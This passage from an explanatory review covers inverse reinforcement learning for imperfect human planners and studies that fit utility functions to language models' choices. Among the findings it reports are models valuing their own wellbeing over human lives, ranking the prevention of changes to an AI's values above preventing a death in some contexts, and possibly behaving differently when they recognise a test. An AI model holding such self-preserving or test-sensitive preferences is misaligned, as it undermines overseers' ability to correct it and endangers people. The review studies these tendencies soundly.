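People also fail because they can't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person as searching for a plan until a limited budget of effort runs out, carrying out the most promising partial plan, and then searching again. The budget is random and, with the paper's usual settings, averages about 38 positions considered per search. The modelled person carries out each plan without slips, so mistakes come from the planning.

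One of their test problems is a maze with three gems, some locked doors, and keys that each work once. An agent that wants the blue gem may use its only key on a door that brings it closer, then get stuck because it should have collected two more keys first. A perfect planner would never do this. But the mistake is good evidence that the agent wanted the blue gem, because only an agent with that goal would have opened that door.

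Tan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the agent's goal at intervals along ten routes, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. Their program's guesses correlated at 0.89 with the average human guess, compared with 0.51 for a program that assumed noisy rationality. When an agent turned back to fetch a forgotten key, people quickly changed their guesses about its goal, but the noisy-rationality program did not, because it treated turning back as another random error.

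The program also inferred goals fairly well when its model of the planner was wrong. Three-quarters of the way through routes chosen by five human volunteers, its top guess was correct 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze and 73 per cent in a game of spelling words with blocks. It did worse with agents that planned very badly. In the block game, its accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agents judged their progress by a much cruder rule.

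These results depend on a short list of possible goals. The program chose among three gems in the maze and five words in the block game. The list left out wasting the key, along with most of the other strange explanations that make it so hard to infer goals from behaviour. Leaving these out is reasonable in a maze, but nobody has a complete list of what people might want from life.

### Learning the bias from data

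Shah and colleagues tried to have a machine learn people's mistakes instead of describing them in advance. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. They recognised that this isn't enough, because a reversed goal and planner, like anti-greedy Nora's, would still fit the behaviour. So they tried two further assumptions. In one version, the machine was given the person's reward function in some tasks, learned from those how the person plans, and used this to infer rewards in other tasks. In the other, it was given none of the rewards but started with a model of a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

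The tests used simulated people in random 14-by-14 mazes, each with rewards on seven squares. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. The version with known rewards used 7,000 demonstrations to learn the planner and inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. Shah and colleagues then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The "naive discounter" in the table is a procrastinator like Mina, who can be tempted away from a larger reward by a small one nearby.

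| Simulated person | Machine assumes perfect planning | Machine assumes noisy rationality | Machine learns the bias from known rewards | Machine learns the bias from a rational start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Noisily rational planner | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Noisy naive discounter | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
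| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the bias was safer on average, because each fixed assumption failed badly for some people. But all four methods used a neural network that could only approximate planning, which lowered their scores a lot. When an exact planner replaced the network, a machine that assumed perfect planning scored 98.1 for the perfect planner and 96.1 for the naive discounter, beating both learning methods. It did well with the discounter probably because a perfect planner needs to know only where the best square is, and the discounter often went there eventually. When the people were also noisy, the exact planner's score fell below 10 for some of them.

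This makes learned biases look promising, but all the evidence comes from simulations. Real people may also make different mistakes in different tasks. For example, a chess player who plans ten moves ahead may still plan badly for retirement.

### Assuming only that people come close

A weaker assumption is that each person falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated amount. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward function that is consistent with this and don't try to explain the mistakes. If $d_k$ records how often person $k$ takes each action in each state, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the stated limit, a reward function $r$ stays in the set when

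$$\max_{d}\, r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every person } k$$

For example, suppose Ana and Ben have the same tastes, and the rewards of salad and cake add up to 1. Ana eats salad 80 per cent of the time, and her average reward is within 0.1 of the best possible. The reward of salad must then be between 0.44 and 0.75. If it were higher, she would lose more than 0.1 by sometimes eating cake, and if it were lower, she would lose more than 0.1 by eating salad so often. Ben eats salad 30 per cent of the time and is within 0.2 of the best possible, which lowers the upper limit to 0.64. Adding more people with the same tastes can narrow the range but never widen it, and neither Ana nor Ben has to be a good planner.

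Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that enough imperfect demonstrators can together reveal the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if none of them comes close to that policy, provided that their behaviour covers enough of the possibilities. In one test, a maze had 20 hidden shortcuts and each demonstrator knew only one. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so a figure near 0 indicates a good inference. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. A method based on noisy rationality hardly improved, going from 0.564 to 0.550, because it rewarded whatever most demonstrators did, including their detours.

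They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. After learning from all five, the model preferred the fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The noisy-rationality method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

All this depends on limits that somebody has to supply. If salad is really worth 0.75 to Ana, and the observer wrongly believes she is within 0.05 of the best, the true reward is excluded from the set. No behaviour could reveal the mistake, because a reward function that values everything equally satisfies every limit, so the set is never empty. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest adjusting the limits by trial and error when nobody knows them. That may work for arithmetic, where a developer can check the answers, but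 it's harder to see how to check whether someone's career is within 10 per cent of the best one for them.

### What people say, and what else they want

People also comment on their own behaviour. Mina might tell a friend every Tuesday that she wishes she had started on Sunday. Suppose a machine initially assigns equal probability to her procrastinating and to her liking to write late, and assumes that 80 per cent of procrastinators but only 20 per cent of contented late writers would say this. Given the remark, it should treat procrastination as four times as likely as the alternative.

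Speech is still behaviour, so the machine needs a model of why people say things as well as why they do things. Mina may only want to sound conscientious. But her reasons for talking to a friend probably differ from her reasons for putting off work, so a mistake in one model needn't be repeated in the other. If her words and actions point to the same goal, together they are better evidence for it than either is alone.

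An observer can also infer some values from others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives the example of a person who doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never met a scorpion indoors, so no choice of theirs shows this, but anyone who knows that they value their health can work it out. The assumption is that people value many things as means to other things, roughly in proportion to how much they expect them to help. In symbols, the value of an outcome $o$ is its value for its own sake, $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_i$:

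$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Suppose Miriam believes a vaccine would cut her chance of flu from 20 to 8 per cent, and she assigns a value of −100 to having flu and −2 to the injection itself. The vaccine should then be worth −2 + 0.12 × 100 = 10 to her. A standard IRL program given data on her trip to the clinic might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would infer nothing about her attitude to flu.

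This is a sensible way to extend what an observer knows to new situations, including disasters that have never happened. It requires an initial set of values and a good idea of what the person believes. Miriam, for example, may have been vaccinated because her employer insisted. The essay leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if they want to only because they believe it is harmless, or serve the preference they would have if they knew the facts.

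### When a wrong model still gives a usable answer

None of these models will ever be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. So it matters how wrong a model can be and still be useful.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise criterion. Let $f$ be the learner's model of how people turn reward functions into policies, and let $g$ describe what people really do. Someone with the reward function $R$ follows the policy $g(R)$. The learner returns a reward function $R_h$ that would explain this policy if its model were right:

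$$f(R_h) = g(R)$$

The model is *robust* to the error if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R$. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order or, on a less strict definition, if they make the same policies optimal. Provided that the reward functions inferred from the same behaviour are all equivalent when the model is right, the model is robust exactly when each real person behaves as it predicts someone with a different but equivalent reward function would.

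A learner that assumes perfect planning has no guarantee of being right if people depart from it in any way. A learner that assumes noisy rationality still finds the right optimal policies as long as people take every action some of the time and take the best actions most often, whatever their exact pattern of mistakes. Mina doesn't meet this condition, because she usually waits on Sundays. The learner gets the whole ranking of policies right only if its sole mistake is about the noise level. A machine that assumed $\lambda = 2$ for a noisily rational person would double every difference in value but keep the policies in the right order.

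Under this criterion, a tiny error in the inferred reward counts the same as a huge one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart two reward functions are. They remove potential shaping and redistribution over successor states, rescale the remainders to a standard size, and take half the distance between them. This measure is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

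Skalse and Abate prove that if small changes in reward lead to small changes in behaviour in a model, as they do under noisy rationality, then even an arbitrarily small error in the model's predictions can make the inferred reward almost as wrong as this measure allows. For example, someone who values cake 0.02 more than salad chooses cake 50.5 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite taste chooses it 49.5 per cent of the time. A model that is wrong by one percentage point can confuse the two.

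One could object that the nearly indifferent person in that case loses almost nothing when a machine brings the wrong food. The distance is large only because the measure rescales weak preferences to the same size as strong ones. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other measures might allow weaker guarantees, and for many purposes a weaker guarantee would be enough.

Their results about the discount factor are harder to dismiss. If a learner is wrong about it by any amount, the distance can be at least half the maximum. Suppose a learner assumes the garden dog's discount factor is 0.9 when it is 0.89. The learner can't detect potential shaping, so the reward function it returns may include an extra term $0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for any potential $\Phi$. But for this dog, only $0.89\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ would be harmless. The difference is $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in the kitchen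 and 0 in the garden, the learner has added a reward of 10 for being in the kitchen, while the dog's real reward for being in the garden is 1.

The same thing happens if the learner is slightly wrong about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so errors of this kind are almost certain in practice. Ruling out extreme reward functions could avoid the problem, but only if the true reward function is certain not to be extreme. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

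### When better models give better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they also first show that a small error in the model of a person can badly distort the inferred preferences. In a simple example, a person chooses a setting on a dial that runs from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ represents which end they prefer. The person is noisily rational, except that people who strongly prefer the low end greatly overrate a tiny range of settings at the top. This range is so narrow that it hardly affects their overall behaviour, so a model that omits it is almost perfect. But if the only observed choice falls in that range, a learner using this model infers a strong preference for the high end. Hong and colleagues prove that an example like this exists for any problem with continuous actions,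 any model and any set of data.

They consider such cases unlikely, since somebody has to place the bias on exactly the actions that the learner happens to see. They then show that a condition called *strong log-concavity* prevents them. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. When both the real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ meet this condition with strength $c$, the expected error in the inferred reward parameters satisfies

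$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The term on the right is the average gap between the two policies, measured by KL divergence. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

The condition can fail in ordinary situations. In one of their examples, a person in a small grid can go up to reach prizes worth $\theta$ and $10 - \theta$, and chooses up with a probability that depends on the larger of the two. The larger prize is worth 9 whether $\theta$ is 1 or 9, so seeing the person go up doesn't help distinguish between those values.

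Hong and colleagues also give a limit on how much a mistake about discounting can matter, but the limit is loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a KL divergence of about 3.6, whereas a model that gave each action a probability of one half would have a divergence of at most 0.7. The limit does shrink to zero as the mistake does, a guarantee that Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that the second assumption usually fails, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds.

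The experiments support the optimistic view in simple settings. Hong and colleagues simulated people in three small mazes who were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping. The error in the inferred reward stayed small whenever the model of the person was nearly right. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Many players misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed expert play inferred the wrong location for the pad. Its estimate improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model.

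This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. The researchers also improved its model by blending in the correct one, which moved it directly towards the truth. Adding a realistic bias to a model of human behaviour might not bring it closer to the truth so directly.

### What data can check

Some of these assumptions lead to testable predictions. Suppose that on Friday Mina's tutor asks her to make a binding choice of evening for writing. Both evenings are still in the future, so she discounts them equally and compares 0.5 × 14 = 7 with 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. She books Sunday 82 per cent of the time. The machine that assumed noisy rationality predicted only 18 per cent, because it had inferred that she liked writing late. A few months of bookings would be enough to show that its model is wrong, unless it also assumed that her tastes change between Friday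 and Sunday.

Predictive accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether a system has inferred the right values. In one test, Shah and colleagues left out the rational starting point and let the machine adjust the planner and the rewards together from scratch. A perfect planner that followed the inferred rewards collected only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the simulated people would do in new mazes. When those people planned perfectly, it was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the rational start. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred the rewards less well.

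So the assumption that people are roughly trying to get what they want is essential, and predictive success can't replace it. It is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. So is the claim that Mina's reward function is known in some tasks, because somebody had to decide what she wanted in those tasks.

Her bookings also leave open which of her preferences a machine should respect. On Friday she prefers to write on Sunday, but on Sunday she prefers to wait. A psychologist might predict both choices perfectly and still not know which one should count. In welfare economics, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have proposed counting only choices people make under good conditions, and setting aside those where there is reason to think the person misunderstood the options. This avoids modelling the person's goals and mistakes in full.

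Facts can help to decide which conditions are good. On Sunday, Mina assumes that she will write on Monday, but she gives up 27 per cent of the time. If she knew this, she would value waiting at only 0.5 × 0.73 × 11 ≈ 4.0, almost exactly the same as writing at once. Her Sunday choice rests partly on a mistake, but correcting it would leave her undecided and wouldn't make her agree with her Friday self. To conclude that she really wants to write on Sunday, someone has to judge that a choice made calmly and in advance has more authority than one made with the work in front of her. Many people would accept that judgement about essays, but they might not accept it about a patient who refuses a treatment in advance and later begs for it.

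## What have behavioural studies of language models' values found?

Language models choose between outcomes described in text consistently enough for a fitted utility function to predict most of their choices. But the function changes with the model's task and with how researchers ask the question. Nobody has yet shown that a model has one detailed set of values that it acts on everywhere.

### From answers to utilities

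Researchers usually start with a list of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They show a model two outcomes at a time and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeat each question because the answers vary, and they swap the order half the time because some models favour one letter. Then they look for one number per outcome that would explain how often the model chooses each one.

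To find those numbers, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a *random-utility model*. It assumes that the value a language model places on an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve. If outcome $x$ has an average value of $\mu_x$ and a variance of $\sigma_x^2$, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

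where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose a model prefers a flat in New York to a horse in 16 of 20 answers, and the horse to a kayak in 14 of 20. If the outcomes' utilities are independent and each has a variance of 0.5, the difference between any two has a standard deviation of 1. The flat's average utility is then 0.84 higher than the horse's, because $\Phi(0.84) = 0.80$, and the horse's is 0.52 higher than the kayak's, because $\Phi(0.52) = 0.70$. The flat's average utility should therefore be 1.36 higher than the kayak's, and the model should choose the flat over the kayak about 91 per cent of the time. Researchers can check this prediction by asking the model to choose between the two. If it usually chose the kayak, no set of average utilities could explain all three results.

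The bell curve is an assumption about the planner, and other assumptions give different numbers. Under noisy rationality with $\lambda = 1$, choosing the flat in 16 of 20 answers implies a difference in utility of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also allows for lapses, in which the model picks an option at random. If 10 per cent of the answers were lapses, the model would have chosen the flat in 83 per cent of the others, and the difference would be 1.61. The flat ranks above the horse under all three assumptions.

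### Evidence for coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 18 open and five proprietary models, using 500 outcomes. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked each model about a subset of 8,965, most chosen to be informative, and collected 20 answers for each pair. They tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had held back, and report that GPT-4o's utilities predicted the preferred outcome 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random.

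More capable models were more coherent. Accuracy on held-back pairs correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

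Newer models show the same pattern. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, in each of four areas, among them religion and public policy. The 28 fits predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and the worst predicted 88.9 per cent.

This is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but weaker evidence of a detailed value system, because many of the pairs are easy. Mazeika and colleagues drew their test pairs at random from a list of 500 outcomes that includes an asteroid devastating the Earth and the gift of a kayak. A model could get most such pairs right by reproducing preferences that almost everybody shares, without having stable preferences in the close cases.

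Their most striking results concern how models trade one good against another. For each good $X$, they fitted a curve to the utility of having $N$ units of it:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Based on these curves, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny ranking nationalities when asked directly.

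Exchange rates like these are very sensitive to small differences in utility. If the curves for two countries both have a slope of 0.5 and one country's curve is 1.15 higher, one life in that country is worth $e^{1.15/0.5} \approx 10$ lives in the other. If the gap were 0.8, the rate would be about 5. So a modest change in how often the model picks each option could halve the rate. The figure of ten is therefore much less certain than the direction of the bias.

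### The same question in a Reddit post

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs. None of these changes gave the model a different reason for choosing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied this reason by asking models to make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In a fifth, "neutral" condition, they asked the question on its own.

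One study tested five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. Each model compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in each of five contexts, making 122,500 choices per model. The overall order hardly changed between contexts. The average correlation was 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes moved significantly in at least one of the ten comparisons between contexts. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9 per cent showed a significant change.

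| Kind of outcome | Average change in rank between two contexts, out of 50 | Comparisons with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human lives | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own survival or values | 2.7 | 22% |
| AI gaining resources or access | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events, such as nuclear war | 1.4 | 7% |

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" fixed at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this difference must be noise, because five imprecise estimates would differ even if the true rates were the same. The ratios are also unstable when the second outcome's utility is close to zero. The changes in rank are more convincing. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay,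 it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

A separate experiment on 15 countries helps to rule out that any change of wording would have had the same effect. Models chose which of two countries had "better vibes", a higher life expectancy and so on. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing the question and 5 per cent for changing how random the model's output was set to be.

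These results don't show that the models' values changed. A ghostwriter might argue for one policy in a newspaper and another on Reddit because the readers are different, without changing their mind about either. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. The neutral question has the same problem. In the experiment on outcomes, it produced the most unusual rankings after the Reddit post, so it seems to be another context rather than a direct measure of the model's underlying preferences.

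### Letting a model answer "it depends"

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, its choice no longer depended on the order. They concluded that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". Counting such answers as ties made the utilities they estimated better at predicting its choices. But a slight preference for the car, combined with a stronger habit of answering "A", would produce the same answers, so the model may still have a preference, though probably a weak one.

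*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied the gap between *stated* and *revealed* preferences in 24 language models. A stated preference is which of two values a model says matters more, and a revealed preference is what it chooses to do in a dilemma. The study covered 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and 3,000 dilemmas, and it let models answer "equal preference" or "depends". The term "revealed" overstates what was measured, since the models were only answering questions about imaginary situations.

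The gap depended heavily on whether models could decline to pick a side. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side on both the abstract values and the dilemmas, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could decline on the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7. It also rose for many other models. Apparently the forced answers about abstract values had included many weak preferences that were poor predictors of the models' choices in the dilemmas. When models could decline in both parts, many of the correlations fell to around zero or below.

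That last result, a low correlation, may reflect a lack of data rather than a conflict between the models' words and choices. Models declined to pick a side in 48 to 100 per cent of the abstract comparisons, and Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the rankings. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model declines 90 per cent of them, 12 comparisons remain, but linking 16 values into one ranking takes at least 15. The high rate of "depends" answers is still informative, and a forced choice would have hidden it.

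Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and consistently so for Claude models. If the ranking described goals that were already guiding the model, a reminder should have helped or made no difference. But long instructions can distract a model, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking was wrong.

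### Prices that do not add up

Asking for amounts instead of choices gives a stricter test of consistency. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a person's tastes to a model and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One was how much the person would pay for an item. The other was how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If a single utility function $U$ lies behind the answers, then for item $x$ at price $p$ and item $y$ at price $q$,

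$$\text{price change for } y = \big[U(y) - q\big] - \big[U(x) - p\big]$$

Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $500 for room X, which costs $400, and up to $600 for room Y, which costs $450. Room Y is then the better bargain by $50, so its price could rise by $50 before the traveller had no preference between the rooms. If the model answers $120 when asked directly how much the price could rise, the two figures differ by $70, or about 16 per cent of the rooms' average price.

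Ford and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 300 questions each, repeating every question 15 times. A statistical test ruled out a single utility function in all nine groups of questions for five of the models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. The best-fitting function differed from the average answers by 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons.

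This is compatible with the orderly choices that Mazeika and colleagues found. In the hotel example, both methods rank room Y higher and differ only in how much better they rate it. A model can rank outcomes consistently without being consistent about how much better one is than another, which is another reason to distrust exchange rates.

The models in this study were estimating what somebody else would pay, so their inconsistency may not extend to their own values. This inconsistency is more worrying for value learning, where a developer might use a language model to turn a person's description of their wishes into a utility function. People's answers about prices also depend on how the question is asked, so Ford and colleagues propose giving people the same questions to find out whether they are more consistent than the models.

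### Choices and the reasons given for them

A model can also be asked why it chose something. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' stated reasons with what their choices implied. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Freedman and Toni then fitted a weight $\beta_f$ to each attribute $f$:

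$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

where $d_f$ is how many levels better option A is on that attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for durability, and $\beta_0$ is zero. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability but one level worse on safety, the total is 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, and the model should choose A 73 per cent of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice. If the model names durability as its main reason, its explanation doesn't match the pattern of its choices.

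The study covered four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning. In each setting and theme, Freedman and Toni used 4,800 answers to fit the weights and 1,200 to test them. The weights correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the test choices. Much of this accuracy comes from the models preferring better ratings, since a rule that weighted all four attributes equally was only about 11 per cent less accurate. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the one that the fitted weights ranked highest 61.0 per cent of the time.

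Many of the mismatches were in choices where two attributes mattered almost equally. The disagreement rate was 42 per cent for such choices, compared with 11 per cent where one attribute clearly dominated. But in three of the settings, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the stated and fitted reasons differed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of these cases, compared with 36.0 per cent for the stated one. So when the two conflict, an observer should usually trust the pattern of choices over the model's explanation.

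Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs". They base the term on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour. They make this claim only about small, artificial decisions. That caution seems right, because a few stable weights are much less than the full set of beliefs and desires an interpretationist would look for.

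### Picking a motivation from a short list

None of these studies could check its results against a model's true values, because nobody knows what those are. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, avoided this problem by assigning the values themselves. They told Llama 3.1-8B to play characters exploring a grid, each with one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", which were moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". The characters produced more than 1.5 million recorded steps, and Starace and Soule trained neural networks to identify each character from its behaviour.

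The networks identified a character's motivation 98 to 100 per cent of the time but its moral outlook only 34.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. A character who wants wealth keeps collecting valuable things, but one who helps a stranger might be acting from compassion, duty or a wish to keep the peace. The networks recognised evil outlooks more often than good ones, averaging 43.0 per cent against 30.5 per cent, perhaps because fewer outlooks lead to betrayal than to kindness. Llama's safety training may also have made its villains easier to recognise by making them behave oddly.

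The networks achieved their near-perfect score for motivations under favourable conditions. They had to choose among four motivations that Starace and Soule had listed in advance, and they learned from thousands of episodes labelled with the right answer. From these labels they could learn how each goal turns into action, as Shah and colleagues' machine did from the known rewards it was given. Starace and Soule also kept only episodes in which the character's behaviour scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with its assigned profile. Characters sometimes came close to stating their motives, for example by asking what a sceptre was worth. An auditor of a real model has no complete list of its possible goals and no labelled examples.

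The networks did much worse when other language models played the same characters.

| Model playing the characters | Motivation identified | Moral outlook identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used in training) | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |
| Guessing | 25% | 11% |

The other models played their assigned roles about as coherently, but in a different style. The networks had partly learned how Llama 3.1-8B behaves when told to want wealth, and less of what they learned applied to wanting wealth in general. The study therefore shows that behaviour can reveal a goal when an observer already knows the candidate goals and how the particular agent pursues each one.

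### Unstable values or a poor instrument?

Language models may have settled preferences between options that differ greatly, such as nuclear war and a small gift, but none between many options that are close. This is a more plausible explanation for the shifting results than the view that models have no stable values at all. That view fits the high rates of "depends" and the tendency to choose whichever option is labelled "A", but it can't explain the correlation of 0.96 between contexts, or utilities that predict more than 90 per cent of new choices. If a model has no settled preference in a close comparison, asking the question more often won't reveal one.

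A model's values might instead depend on context. A person can reasonably be more frank with friends than with customers and still have values. The best evidence for this is that Trhlik and colleagues found systematic changes between contexts. All five models favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script and richer ones more when answering the bare question. Still, any inconsistency could be called a context-dependent value if anything can count as context, just as any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. The idea is useful only if a few features of the context predict what the model will prefer in new cases, and five contexts are too few to show that.

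The third possibility is that the instrument is poor. Llama-3.1-405B's correlation rose from 0.2 to 0.7 because researchers offered it more possible answers, not because the model changed. Ford and colleagues' two ways of asking about prices gave conflicting results, which is also evidence against the instrument, or at least against treating different questions as interchangeable. Models may also answer differently when they recognise a test.

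These explanations can all be partly true. The evidence fits best with the view that broad preferences are stable, while fine-grained ones are partly unsettled and partly badly measured. Some of the fine-grained preferences matter most for safety, such as how a model weighs its own survival against a human life. Researchers could learn more by fitting a model's utilities in one context and then giving it real tasks in the same context. If the essay-writing utilities predicted what the model did while writing essays, and the Reddit utilities did not, that would support context-dependent values. If neither did, bad measurement would be the more likely explanation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* partly does this by using fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and it reports a gap between its models' utilities and their behaviour.

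### What a fitted utility function establishes

If a utility function fits a model's answers well, the answers follow a pattern, and researchers can use the function to predict further answers to the same kind of question. Two models that give the same answers will get the same fitted utilities, so the utilities supervene on the recorded answers by construction. A good fit can't show whether the models' values also supervene on those answers.

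Fitted utilities also mix beliefs with desires. Mazeika and colleagues told models that the options were observations about the world, and asked which "implied state of the world" they preferred. As they point out, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on the news that it has been. An observer unaware of this belief might conclude that the model cares little about cancer patients.

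A coherent utility function may not represent the model's own values. Mazeika and colleagues also told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as particular American politicians, and fitted utilities to those answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce many coherent value profiles. The profile that appears when nobody assigns a character might be the model's own, or it might belong to another character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play. A behaviourist could reply that if the model never drops a character, that character's values are the model's own, but changes in the model's behaviour between contexts suggest that it does not always play the assistant in the same way.

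A utility function fitted to a model's answers may not guide what the model does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new pairs of options rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But in open-ended questions it named its highest-utility option only 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before training. A developer who looked only at the paired choices would have overestimated how firmly the model had adopted the new values.

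## Can testing or looking inside a model tell good values from good behaviour?

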